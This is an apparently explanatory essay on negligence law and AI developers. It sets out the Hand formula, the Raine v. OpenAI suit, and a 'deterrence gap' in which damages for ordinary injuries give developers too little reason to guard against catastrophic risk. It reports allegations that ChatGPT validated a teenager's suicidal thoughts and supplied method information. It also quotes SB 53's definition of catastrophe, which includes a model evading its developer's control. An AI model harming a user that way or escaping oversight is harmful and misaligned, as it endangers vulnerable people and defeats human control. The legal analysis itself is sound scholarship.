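# Underdeterrence of catastrophic AI risk when courts award damages only for ordinary injuries

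## What does a court weigh in an AI negligence suit, and what does the developer pay?

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue for injuries others have wrongly caused. Its most general claim is negligence, under which anyone who injures someone by failing to take reasonable care must pay for the injury. Judges built this rule case by case, and they can apply it to new activities without new legislation. It applied to cars when they were new, and it now applies to companies that develop AI.

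Damages compensate victims and give people a reason to be careful, and much of the economic analysis of tort law is about whether that reason is strong enough. With AI, the difficulty arises when the same precaution guards against two very unequal dangers. Suppose a developer cuts short the testing of a new model. Longer testing would have found faults that hurt individual users, and it might also have found that the model can help someone make a weapon that kills thousands. When one hurt user sues, the court may weigh both dangers in deciding whether the developer should have kept testing, but the developer pays only for that user's injury. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened, and if it does happen, the damages will probably exceed everything the developer owns. So a company may save money by skipping a precaution that the law requires. Economists use the term underdeterrence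 for any case where the law gives an actor too little reason to take precautions that are worth their cost to society.

### The elements of negligence

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) breaks a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The plaintiff must show that each is more likely than not. The duty is a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, and defendants seldom contest it. Breach means falling below the due-care standard, the level of precaution needed to avoid a finding of negligence. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable.

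A negligence claim requires an injury, so carelessness alone is not enough, however bad. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic ticket, but no one has a negligence claim. In the same way, a developer that takes an appalling risk owes no damages if no one is injured.

Courts judge breach objectively, by comparing the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in the same line of work, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used safety technique. Following industry custom is not a complete defence either, because the whole industry may take too little care. But Choi would not expect a reasonable AI developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice.

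It is still fairly unclear how negligence law will apply to large general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Makers of defective products face stricter rules, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung found little if any case law on what the duty of care requires of companies that build general-purpose models. Plaintiffs have filed suits since then, but few have produced case law. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a companion chatbot, and by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle.

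### The Hand formula

How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, which Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, decided in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted her mooring lines, and she sank with a cargo of flour. The man employed to tend her had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help in time. Hand had to say whether leaving the barge untended was careless, and he made the answer depend on three quantities: the probability that a barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L:

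B < PL

The product PL is an expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. *Misalignments in Tort Law* (Porat, 2011) gives an example in which someone's activity creates an expected harm of 10 to a neighbour's property, and precautions costing 7 would remove it. The 10 might be a one-in-ten chance of destroying a shed worth 100. Since 7 is less than 10, failing to take the precautions is negligent. If they cost 12, skipping them would not be negligent, and the shed's owner would bear the loss even though someone else's activity caused it.

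The same case shows that courts judge breach by the risk before the accident but measure compensation by the harm that followed. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, the standard summary of American doctrine, the likelihood of harm must be foreseeable to the actor at the time of the conduct. The court therefore considers the one-in-ten chance of losing the shed, even though the shed is already gone by the time of trial. The neighbour receives 100 if the shed is lost and nothing in the nine cases out of ten where it survives. The injurer's expected liability, the sum of each possible award multiplied by its probability, is therefore 10. This equals the expected harm that made the conduct negligent, so an injurer who does the calculation will spend 7 to avoid it.

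Porat uses the term "alignment principle" for this match between the risks that define negligence and the harms for which the negligent party pays, and he calls departures from it misalignments. The match gives injurers an incentive to take every precaution that passes Hand's test. If damages leave out some of the expected harm (PL) that the court counted, an injurer may no longer find the precaution worth its cost.

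Porat cites several scholars who found that, in practice, American courts rarely apply the formula or even mention it. He also cites a survey by Patrick Kelley and Laurel Wendt, which found that the standard jury instructions in most states do not reflect it. California's instruction, for example, tells jurors that negligence is a failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm, and that they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. It involves no multiplication and does not mention cost. Porat replies that courts often use the underlying idea without the algebra, and that his argument needs only "some comparison between burden and risks". That seems right up to a point. If jurors expect more care where more is at stake, the economic reasoning is still correct about the direction of the effect. But a jury's sense of what a careful company would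 do will not produce a sharp threshold, so any worked example with exact numbers makes the due-care standard look more predictable than it is.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. His parents sued in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that the chatbot fostered his dependence on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. They bring two negligence claims, for defective design and failure to warn, along with claims under product liability and consumer protection law.

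The parents say that OpenAI owed a duty of reasonable care to all foreseeable users, including vulnerable minors. To show breach, they list the precautions a reasonable company would have taken: thorough testing before release, consistent safety instructions for the model, a hard stop for conversations about suicide, age verification and parental controls. Much of their supporting detail amounts to an argument that B was small. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that the company could already cut off a conversation, since ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

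In their *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, the parents added that OpenAI once had such a stop and removed it. They allege that the company's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. By their account, OpenAI replaced that rule five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 with an instruction not to quit such conversations, and in February 2025 it dropped self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The family's lawyers told *TIME* (Ostrovsky, 2025) that this changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

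The burden of a precaution may include more than engineering costs. The amended pleading reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental-health problems. A court using Hand's reasoning could count that loss as part of the burden (B).

OpenAI contests both breach and causation. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the company says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on user mental health, and built safety guardrails into its models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's further claims that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Both questions remain undecided.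 MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed early in 2026 to coordinate twelve wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and stayed them pending assignment of a trial judge. The Superior Court of California's coordination order (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases.

If the parents win, what they can recover follows from this one death:

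| Claim | What the parents seek |
|---|---|
| On Adam's behalf | His pain and suffering before death, his economic losses, and punitive damages |
| On their own behalf | Loss of his companionship and support, funeral costs, the household services and financial help he would have provided |
| Under consumer protection law | A refund of his subscription and an injunction requiring safeguards such as age verification and independent audits |

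The injunction would protect other users by governing the developer's future conduct, but it would add nothing to the damages. Only punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter, could raise the total well above the family's own loss.

In the original complaint, the parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. They say the compressed work belonged to the team that evaluates *catastrophic* risks before each release. If that is true, the same shortcut weakened the company's protection against both the harm Adam suffered and far larger harms. In the negligence counts, however, the parents rely on foreseeable danger to vulnerable users, not on the risk of a catastrophe that more testing might have averted.

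### Whether a catastrophe that did not happen counts

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines catastrophic AI risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

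For the economics of deterrence, $1 billion is a low threshold, because OpenAI, which the Raines say is valued at $300 billion, could probably pay a judgment of that size. The incentive problem is worst when there is a small chance of harm so large that no court could collect full damages for it. Economists would worry about catastrophic risk, or tail risk, in this sense. Ordinary harm is an injury small enough that the victim can sue and collect in full. Adam Raine's death is ordinary harm only in this technical sense.

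The argument about required precautions that are cheaper to skip assumes that a court judging breach in a suit over ordinary harm will count the catastrophic risk that the same precaution would have reduced. General doctrine offers good support for this assumption. Under the *Restatement*, breach depends on the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of any harm that may follow, and the burden of precautions, and none of these factors is limited to the plaintiff's own injury. Hand reasoned the same way in *Carroll Towing*. The case concerned the loss of a barge and its flour, but he based the owner's duty on the danger that a drifting barge poses to everything around it.

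Porat argues that courts should and do consider all the foreseeable risks a defendant created, unless some special policy intervenes. In his view, even a risk too small to justify a precaution by itself belongs in the total. He is arguing against a rule that limits recovery to harms within the risks that made the conduct negligent. That rule can reduce what a plaintiff collects even after the court finds a breach.

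Foreseeability should not be a major obstacle, at least for the dangers that people already discuss. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many experts warn of serious misuse and that many frontier companies acknowledge the possibility. The California legislature also found in SB 53 that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A court could find that persuasive, though a legislative finding does not itself create a rule of liability.

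Still, the assumption is untested for catastrophic AI risk. No reported decision has held an AI developer negligent towards one injured person because of a catastrophe that might have befallen others. Porat's example of a precaution costing 7 against an expected harm of 10 offers a close analogy. Suppose half of that harm is emotional distress, for which courts award nothing. Porat says he is not certain whether courts would find the injurer negligent because 7 is less than 10, or not negligent because 7 is more than 5. The law does not exclude catastrophic harm from compensation in this way, but most of it will go uncompensated, and a judge might be tempted to treat it similarly.

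There are also practical reasons for doubt. Porat observes that judges and juries tend to focus on the one unusual risk that seems to explain an accident and forget the others. In a case like *Raine*, that would be the risk of suicide. Judges can exclude evidence that would inflame a jury more than inform it, and a defendant would probably object on that ground to testimony about engineered pandemics in a suit over a single death. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges also sometimes limit a company's exposure to "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability, although that concern bears more on who may recover than on whether the defendant was careless. A quick answer is unlikely, because most viable tort claims settle before judgment and a jury that finds negligence need not say which dangers it considered.

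A court that accepted the assumption would still have to apply it to each precaution separately. A hard stop for conversations about suicide does not make biological weapons less dangerous, so the risk of a pandemic is no reason to require one. Longer testing before release or better monitoring for misuse could plausibly reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harm, so the assumption matters for precautions like these. If courts reject it, a developer could lawfully skip any such precaution that costs more than the ordinary harm it prevents, however large the catastrophic risk.

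## When is it cheaper to skip a required precaution and pay the claims?

If a court does count the catastrophe, the developer has a legal duty to take some precautions that ordinary injuries alone would not justify. It has a financial reason to take them only if they cost less than the claims it would face for leaving them out.

Let B be the yearly cost of a precaution, as in Hand's formula. Let Δo be the amount by which the precaution lowers expected ordinary harm in a year, and Δc the amount by which it lowers expected catastrophic harm. (The Greek letter delta is the usual symbol for a change.) The precaution is worth Δo + Δc to society, so due care requires it if

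B < Δo + Δc

The test counts only the harm that a precaution would prevent, because a precaution has no value against an accident it could not have stopped. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, illustrates this with *City of Piqua v. Morris*, a flood case from 1918. The defendant had taken too little care, but the flood was so severe that proper defences would also have failed. One should therefore count only moderate floods when deciding how much flood protection to buy.

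The developer's own calculation leaves out Δc. If it skips the precaution, it saves B and pays for the ordinary injuries that the precaution would have prevented, which come to Δo in an average year. It pays nothing for the added risk of catastrophe, since nobody can sue before one happens or collect in full afterwards. Gabriel Weil, a law professor writing for LawAI, calls such risks uninsurable and thinks liability handles them badly when smaller accidents are unlikely to come first as a warning. So skipping is cheaper for the developer if B > Δo, and the law requires a precaution that the developer would rather skip whenever

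Δo < B < Δo + Δc

This range of costs is the deterrence gap. Its width is Δc, so it is widest for the precautions that do most to prevent a catastrophe.

Ben-Shahar writes that when liability leaves out some of the harm that care could have prevented, the injurer "may (but not necessarily)" take too little care, because the injurer compares the cost of due care with the reduced liability. A shortfall in damages changes behaviour only if the precaution costs more than the damages the injurer would pay but less than the harm the court would count in deciding whether the precaution was required.

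The condition also assumes, for simplicity, that a developer minimises its expected costs and gives no weight to its own ruin, and that everyone with a valid ordinary claim sues and collects. It further assumes incremental liability, under which a negligent developer pays only for the injuries that due care would have prevented, not for every injury its models cause.

### A $40 million safeguard

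In an invented example, a programme of testing and monitoring costs a developer $40 million a year. It reduces the expected ordinary harm from the developer's models from $45 million a year to $25 million, so Δo is $20 million. It also lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, so Δc is $50 million (one ten-thousandth of $500 billion).

Due care requires the safeguard because it costs $40 million a year and prevents $70 million in expected harm, a net gain to society of $30 million. But a developer that skips it saves $40 million and pays only $20 million in claims, so it gains $20 million a year by being negligent.

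Changing only the cost of the safeguard gives the other possible outcomes:

| Yearly cost | Does due care require it? | Cheaper course for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Yes, since 15 < 70 | Take it, since the claims would cost $20 million |
| $40 million | Yes, since 40 < 70 | Skip it and pay $20 million in claims |
| $80 million | No, since 80 > 70 | Skip it and pay nothing |

Skipping a legally required safeguard saves the developer money only when the safeguard costs between $20 million and $70 million. At $15 million, ordinary claims alone give the developer enough reason to buy it, and it also protects against catastrophe at no extra cost. This case may be fairly common, since some monitoring that catches small misuse would also catch large misuse. At $80 million, the safeguard costs more than it is worth on these figures, and the developer is right to skip it.

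If the court had ignored the catastrophe, it would have compared $40 million with $20 million and found no negligence. The developer would have skipped the safeguard and paid nothing, leaving injured users to bear the whole $45 million. A court that counts the catastrophe finds the developer negligent, which shifts $20 million of that loss from the users to the developer. But the developer still skips the safeguard, so the same injuries happen and the chance of catastrophe is no lower.

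Even a small catastrophic risk could make the developer negligent here. Ordinary harm already justifies $20 million of the safeguard's cost, and reducing the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 25,000 would justify the other $20 million. Nobody can measure such a probability with much confidence, and expert witnesses would presumably dispute it at trial. Above that threshold, though, a larger reduction does not increase the developer's financial incentive to adopt the safeguard. If the safeguard lowered the chance by 1 in 100, that reduction would be worth $5 billion a year, but the developer would still face only $20 million in claims for skipping it.

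Uncertainty about the due-care standard often leads people to take extra care, but Porat points out that it does so only when the damages are high enough. An injurer whose liability comes to 5 will not spend more than 5 to avoid it, however uncertain the standard is. By the same reasoning, a developer facing $20 million in expected claims will not spend $40 million on a safeguard to avoid them. The expected claims are lower still if a jury might find the developer careful enough without the safeguard.

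Real precautions often come in degrees, unlike the all-or-nothing safeguard considered so far. Porat gives the example of a driver who can slow down by one mile per hour or by five. Suppose the first $10 million of the programme pays for tests that catch faults in everyday use and prevents $15 million of ordinary harm. The other $30 million pays for work on weapons and cyberattacks, which prevents $5 million of ordinary harm and all $50 million of the catastrophic harm. The developer will buy only the everyday tests, because that costs $15 million, including $5 million in claims, against $20 million for skipping everything and $40 million for buying everything. The company would not look careless in general, because its record would be poor only on the kinds of harm that do not lead to lawsuits.

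### Injuries that bring no claim

The figure of $20 million assumes that every user with a valid claim sues and collects. Ben-Shahar notes that victims may not bring suits because of the cost or because they lack information, and that this dilutes deterrence. Let s be the share of preventable ordinary harm for which the developer actually pays. Skipping is then cheaper whenever B is more than s × Δo, and the gap becomes

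s × Δo < B < Δo + Δc

The upper limit doesn't change, because the court counts foreseeable harm whether or not the victims sue, but the lower limit falls. If the developer pays for half of the preventable injuries, its expected claims drop from $20 million to $10 million, and it will skip the $15 million safeguard it would otherwise have bought.

The best-known evidence on how low s can be comes from medical malpractice. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched a sample of New York hospital records from 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Negligence had injured 280 of the patients, and 8 of them filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they estimated that about 1.5 percent of negligently injured patients filed claims, with a margin of error from zero to 3.2 percent. Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah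 and Colorado*, found a similar pattern in records from 1992, with 97 percent of negligently injured patients not suing.

Putting 3 percent into the formula would cut the developer's expected claims to $600,000 a year, but that takes the data too far, because the figures are shares of patients rather than of harm. In Utah and Colorado, the patients who did not sue were much more likely to have only a minor disability, so the claims covered a larger share of the harm than of the victims. The data are also more than thirty years old and come from hospitals. It is still discouraging that poor and elderly patients were especially likely not to sue, and that 14 of the 18 claims filed by patients in the Utah and Colorado sample involved no negligence that the reviewers could find. Such claims cost a defendant money, but they give it little extra reason to be careful if being careful doesn't prevent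 them.

Chatbot users may be even less able than patients to tell that a developer left out a precaution. But AI companies attract organised litigation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, including a proposed class action. An attorney general can sue without waiting for each injured user to hire a lawyer, and a class action can combine claims too small to bring alone. Both could raise s well above the hospital figures. There seems to be no comparable estimate of s for AI.

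### Harms that count towards breach but not towards damages

The deterrence gap is a new case of a problem Porat found in several older parts of tort law. In his example, a precaution costs 7 and would prevent a harm of 10, half of which is distress that damages don't cover. If the court counts the distress when deciding negligence, an injurer who skips the precaution is negligent but expects to pay only 5, so he will not spend 7. The 5 of recoverable harm corresponds to Δo and the 5 of distress to Δc.

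Porat thinks the law may have good reason, even in economic terms, to exclude emotional harm, because it is expensive to prove and plaintiffs can exaggerate or fake it. Those reasons do not apply to catastrophes. Nobody would doubt that thousands of deaths were real, but the developer could not pay the damages.

His example of the stairway railings is closer to the AI case, because the people whose harm goes uncompensated are not the people who receive damages. A factory has 100 employees, five of whom are disabled. Railings would cost 80 and would reduce the expected harm from falls by 30 for the able-bodied workers and by 60 for the disabled workers. Neither reduction alone would justify the railings, but the total of 90 does, so an employer who does not install them is negligent. Suppose courts award damages only to the disabled workers, on the ground that the employer would not have been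 negligent without them. The employer will then skip the railings, because paying 60 in expected claims is cheaper than spending 80.

The disabled workers also go without railings, although the law gives them full compensation. Porat notes that money rarely leaves an injured person as well off as if they had never been hurt. Similarly, a developer that skips the $40 million safeguard exposes its users to $20 million of injuries that the safeguard would have prevented. Ordinary users are less safe because courts don't award damages for a catastrophe, even if every one of those users can sue.

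The rule behind the railings example could also reduce what those users collect. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a negligent party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct negligent, so a hunter who hands a child a loaded gun is not liable if the child drops it on her toe. A developer could argue that only the risk of catastrophe made it negligent to skip the safeguard, and that an injured user should recover nothing. Porat's view is that all the foreseeable risks count together. This is more convincing for the railings, where neither risk alone was enough to make skipping them negligent, than for the safeguard, where the $50 million of catastrophic harm alone exceeds the cost.

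Porat sums up the possible combinations of standard and damages in a table. In simplified wording, and assuming that courts and injurers make no mistakes about the standard, it reads:

| | Damages too low | Damages equal to the harm | Damages too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard too low** | Too little care | Too little care | Too little care |
| **Standard efficient** | Too little care | Right amount of care | Right amount of care |
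| **Standard too high** | Too little care | Right amount of care | Too much care |

The deterrence gap is a case in which the standard of care is efficient but damages are too low. In Porat's example, the expected harm is 10, the standard requires precautions costing up to 10, and liability is 5. The injurer spends no more than 5 on precautions, because beyond that paying the damages is cheaper.

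If the court ignored the catastrophe when setting the standard of care, the developer would be in the top row instead, where there is too little care whatever the damages. A developer that meets a lax standard owes nothing, so larger awards do not affect it. This is a good reason to count the catastrophe, even though doing so does not secure the safeguard. Once the standard is right, anything that raises the cost of negligence can improve the developer's behaviour.

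Damages can also be too low because they depend heavily on the victim's lost earnings, while courts require the same care towards rich and poor. Porat supposes that the standard of care is 10 for everyone and that damages for a low-income victim are 5. Drivers in a poor neighbourhood then have reason to take care worth only 5. A developer whose product mostly harms people with low earnings is in a similar position, and its expected claims may be well below the ordinary harm that a court would count against it.

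### Is the mismatch a defect?

Porat treats a mismatch between the standard of care and the damages as a sign that the law is probably inefficient. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, replied that these mismatches in negligence law are deliberate. He accepts what he calls partial alignment, the view that a defendant should not have to pay for a kind of harm that the duty of care did not cover. But he rejects full alignment, under which the law would give each harm the same value when setting the duty as when awarding damages.

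Geistfeld objects that fully aligning damages with the duty of care would turn damages into a price. If the payment were worth as much as the care, the law would have no reason to prefer one to the other, and a company could choose to be careless and pay. Geistfeld says negligence law does not offer that choice. For centuries, English and American courts have held that it is better to prevent an irreparable injury than to pay for it afterwards. Where money is an inadequate remedy, a court can sometimes forbid the conduct altogether. It cannot sensibly forbid driving, even though driving will always injure someone, so it requires drivers to take reasonable care. When courts set that duty, they can value safety at more than any sum they later award.

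Geistfeld's main example is wrongful death. When courts decide how much care to require, they count the risk of death, including the loss of everything a person would have enjoyed in life. But in the great majority of states, nobody can recover damages for that loss, because the person who suffered it is dead. As a result, awards can be badly out of proportion to the injury. Geistfeld cites jury verdicts in New York City from 1984 to 1993, which averaged over $1 million for a wrongful death, over $3 million for brain damage and over $500,000 for a herniated disc.

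He explains the difference between rich and poor victims in a similar way. Everyone's physical safety deserves equal protection, so the duty must be the same for all. Damages replace what a particular person lost, and some people lose more income than others, so the law has to use one valuation for the duty and another for damages if it is to treat people equally.

Porat agrees that wrongful death is a misalignment but does not accept that it shows a principle, and he sees no value in misalignment for its own sake. He treats death as a special case because the main victim cannot be compensated and tort law normally relies on the victim to sue. Some jurisdictions also narrow the shortfall in damages by awarding the estate the dead person's lost future income or by paying the survivors for the loss of life. Geistfeld relies on punitive damages and criminal liability, rather than compensation,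 to stop people from treating damages as a price. Porat answers that courts do not routinely impose either one in any of the misalignments Porat discusses.

Geistfeld seems right that a developer has no legal entitlement to skip a required safeguard and pay the claims instead. But he also concedes that self-interested people will value harms by the damages they would have to pay, which is the same assumption that produces the deterrence gap. On incentives, then, he and Porat disagree mainly about how often the backstop works, and Porat's doubt about that is a serious one.

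The comparison with wrongful death also helps gauge the size of the problem. Even without any catastrophic risk, a developer whose product kills a user usually pays for less than the whole loss, so part of Δo goes unpaid in the cases where ordinary harm is gravest. That shortfall is limited because the family can still recover a substantial sum. For catastrophic harm, the developer leaves all of Δc out of its calculation. Geistfeld's justification for valuing safety above damages would apply at least as strongly to the possible victims of a catastrophe as to a single user. It gives a court a reason to require the safeguard, but it does not make the safeguard cheaper for the developer than paying the claims.

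Geistfeld's views may have some influence on how courts treat AI. The American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced that he would lead the institute's project on AI liability, and The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan as a reporter alongside him.

The philosopher of law Jules Coleman criticised Porat on different grounds. In *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), he argues that tort law has its own kind of alignment, unrelated to efficiency. Duty, breach, causation and harm are aligned if together they justify giving the plaintiff a power to hold the defendant liable. In Coleman's view, a mismatch between the damages and the figure in Hand's formula may interest an economist but is not a failing of tort law as such. Someone who accepts this can still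 worry about the deterrence gap, but as a problem for public policy, which tort law may or may not be the best tool to solve.

Coleman also shows numerically that damages can deter without covering the whole harm, which is more useful for AI than his conceptual point. Suppose the harm is 10 and a court awards only 5. An injurer who can prevent the harm for 3 will still do so. One who would have to spend 6 will not, but any award above 6 would change his mind. Porat accepts this too. If a precaution costs 2 and the expected harm is 100, liability for just over 2 percent of the harm is enough. He favours full compensation because courts rarely know the cost of a precaution precisely enough to set a smaller award that works.

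In the safeguard example, the developer's expected payments are $50 million less than the harm the court counts, but only $20 million less than the cost of the safeguard. Adding a little more than $20 million a year to the expected cost of negligence would therefore make the safeguard worth buying, even if nobody collected full damages for a catastrophe.

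## Does it matter which injuries a negligent developer must pay for?

Skipping the $40 million safeguard was cheaper because, under incremental liability, the developer pays only for the $20 million of ordinary harm that the safeguard would have prevented. Another $25 million of harm a year would happen even with the safeguard. Under full liability, a negligent party pays for every injury its activity causes, even those that due care would not have prevented. The developer would then face $45 million in claims, so it would spend the $40 million on the safeguard instead.

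In principle, a negligent developer pays only for the injuries that the missing safeguard would have prevented (incremental liability), because courts require but-for causation. In practice, nobody may be able to tell which injuries those are, and the developer may then pay for every injury or for none. Economists have debated since 1980 how this affects incentives, but they have mostly assumed that damages cover the whole harm.

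### Why the choice first seemed harmless

In *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) studied when an injurer has to pay for harm, which he called the scope of liability. As Ben-Shahar summarises the results for negligence, injurers will take due care as long as the scope covers every harm that due care would have prevented. Extending it further doesn't change their behaviour, since a careful injurer pays nothing either way. A scope that leaves out some preventable harm can lead to too little care, as it does in the deterrence gap.

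Shavell's formal model of negligence also implied that courts should hold negligent injurers liable for large losses and excuse them from small ones, as the law professor Mark Grady points out in *Causation and Foreseeability* (2013). Shavell himself called this result unrealistic. AI developers are in roughly the opposite position to the model's injurers, because they can pay for small losses but not the largest.

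In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a case discussed in this literature, a speeding streetcar reached a point on its route just as a tree fell there. At a lower speed it would have been somewhere else, so the speeding was a but-for cause of the accident. But speeding does not make a streetcar more likely to be hit by a falling tree, and the court did not count the speeding against the driver.

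Something similar could happen if a developer cut an AI model's tests short and released it a month early. Anyone hurt by the model during that month could correctly say that proper testing would have kept it off the market at the time. But tests are required because they find faults, not because they delay release, so a court would probably treat the injury as a coincidence unless longer testing could have caught the fault that caused it.

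Landes and Posner (1983), in *Causation in Tort Law*, went further than Shavell. According to Ben-Shahar, they argued that an economic analysis can mostly do without causation, because once a court has worked out who should have taken which precautions, asking who caused the accident adds nothing. They saw no danger in making a negligent party pay for accidents it could not have prevented, as long as courts never misjudge the standard of care. Such payments would work like punitive damages, and anyone could avoid them by taking due care. But they added that these conditions were too restrictive to be realistic.

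If damages cover all the preventable harm, incremental liability already makes carelessness cost a developer more than care, so deterrence doesn't require the additional payments under full liability. Those payments could make care the less expensive choice if damages cover only part of the preventable harm.

### Kahan's fence

Grady (1983), in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence*, pointed out that many economists had assumed full liability when they modelled negligence. Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, made the argument more formal and gave its best-known example, in which due care requires the owner of a sports ground to build a 10-foot fence, but he builds a 9-foot one. If a ball flies over and hurts a passer-by, he should pay only if it crossed between 9 and 10 feet, because a higher ball would have cleared the proper fence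 too.

Some invented figures illustrate how much the choice of rule affects the owner's costs. Balls that cross above 10 feet do $10,000 of harm a year, and a fence taller than 10 feet would stop too few of them to be worth building. Balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet do another $2,400 of harm a year, or $200 for each inch. Raising the fence from 9 to 10 feet costs $1,200 a year, or $100 an inch.

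| Height of fence | Saved on fencing | Claims under full liability | Claims under incremental liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 9 feet 11 inches | $100 | $10,200 | $200 |
| 9 feet | $1,200 | $12,400 | $2,400 |

Taking one inch off the fence raises the claims against the owner from nothing to $10,200 under full liability, while under incremental liability each missing inch adds $200. Either way, he does best to build the full 10 feet, which is why the mistake in the older models went unnoticed for so long.

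The rules lead the owner to different choices if the passers-by recover only part of their losses, say 40 percent. Under incremental liability, a 9-foot fence now brings claims of $960 and saves $1,200, so the owner leaves off the top foot. Under full liability, he builds the top foot because the claims would be $4,960, well above the saving.

Another imperfection, which Grady examined, is that people often don't know exactly how much care the law requires. In his example, a dam's walls are 110 feet high, but due care requires 120. Before any accident, the owner might expect only $100,000 in liability, so he would not spend much to find out the right height. Once the dam has overflowed and done $1 million of damage, both sides have a reason to study the question closely, so courts may know the standard better than the owner did when he built the dam.

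An owner who has to guess the proper height of a wall will build too high under full liability, because if the wall is slightly too low, he pays even for floods that the proper wall would not have held back. Grady calls this a "sword of Damocles". Under incremental liability, he is tempted to build slightly too low, because leaving out a necessary foot of wall saves its price and adds only slightly more than that to the expected claims, while adding an unnecessary foot costs him its full price.

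Grady notes that companies with very many accidents, such as car manufacturers, can often estimate expected harm about as well as a court can. A developer with millions of users may be able to do this for ordinary injuries, but it has no comparable record of catastrophes to base an estimate on.

Tabbach found in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity* (2011) that the effect of the causation requirement under imperfect conditions also depends on the type of precaution. If the precaution's cost does not rise with the amount of activity, small errors in estimating damages do not stop injurers from complying. Testing before release is roughly this type of precaution, since it costs the same however many people later use the model. But the error in the safeguard example is large, because the damages leave out $50 million of the $70 million in expected harm that the safeguard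 would prevent.

### Both rules applied to the safeguard

For the safeguard, the size of the bill under full liability depends on R, the ordinary harm that would remain even if the developer took due care. A negligent developer pays Δo + R, so the deterrence gap becomes

Δo + R < B < Δo + Δc

In the example, R is $25 million, so full liability narrows the gap from between $20 million and $70 million to between $45 million and $70 million. The $40 million safeguard now falls outside the gap, so the developer complies, but a $60 million safeguard would still be cheaper to skip. Full liability closes the gap completely only if R is at least as large as Δc, so the injuries nobody could reasonably have prevented must cost at least as much as the catastrophic risk.

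There is no reason to expect that, because the two quantities are unrelated. Suppose the developer makes its models safer for everyday use in some other way, so that ordinary harm is now $30 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The safeguard still prevents $20 million of ordinary harm and $50 million of expected catastrophic harm, so due care still requires it. But skipping it now costs the developer only $30 million under full liability and $20 million under incremental liability. Both are less than the safeguard's $40 million cost, so the developer skips it under either rule.

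The main weakness of full liability as an answer to the deterrence gap, it seems to me, is that it gives a developer more incentive to guard against catastrophes when its products injure more people in ways it could not reasonably have prevented. A developer with a good record on ordinary harm has the least incentive, even if its models are just as dangerous in the hands of someone making a weapon.

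Full liability also depends on injured people bringing claims. In the original example, with $45 million of harm, the developer complies only if it expects to pay for more than 89 percent of the harm (40 divided by 45). If nobody claims for half the harm, it expects to pay $22.5 million and skips the safeguard. Few negligently injured hospital patients sued in New York, Utah and Colorado, so it seems unlikely that claims would cover 89 percent of the harm.

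Some people would also object that a developer should not pay for injuries its carelessness did not cause, whatever the effect on incentives. Richard Wright, a law professor who has criticised economic theories of causation since the 1980s, faults them for assuming that the law should maximise total welfare "rather than justice" (quoted in Hylton (2015), *Causation Theory and Tort Law*).

### When nobody can tell which injuries were preventable

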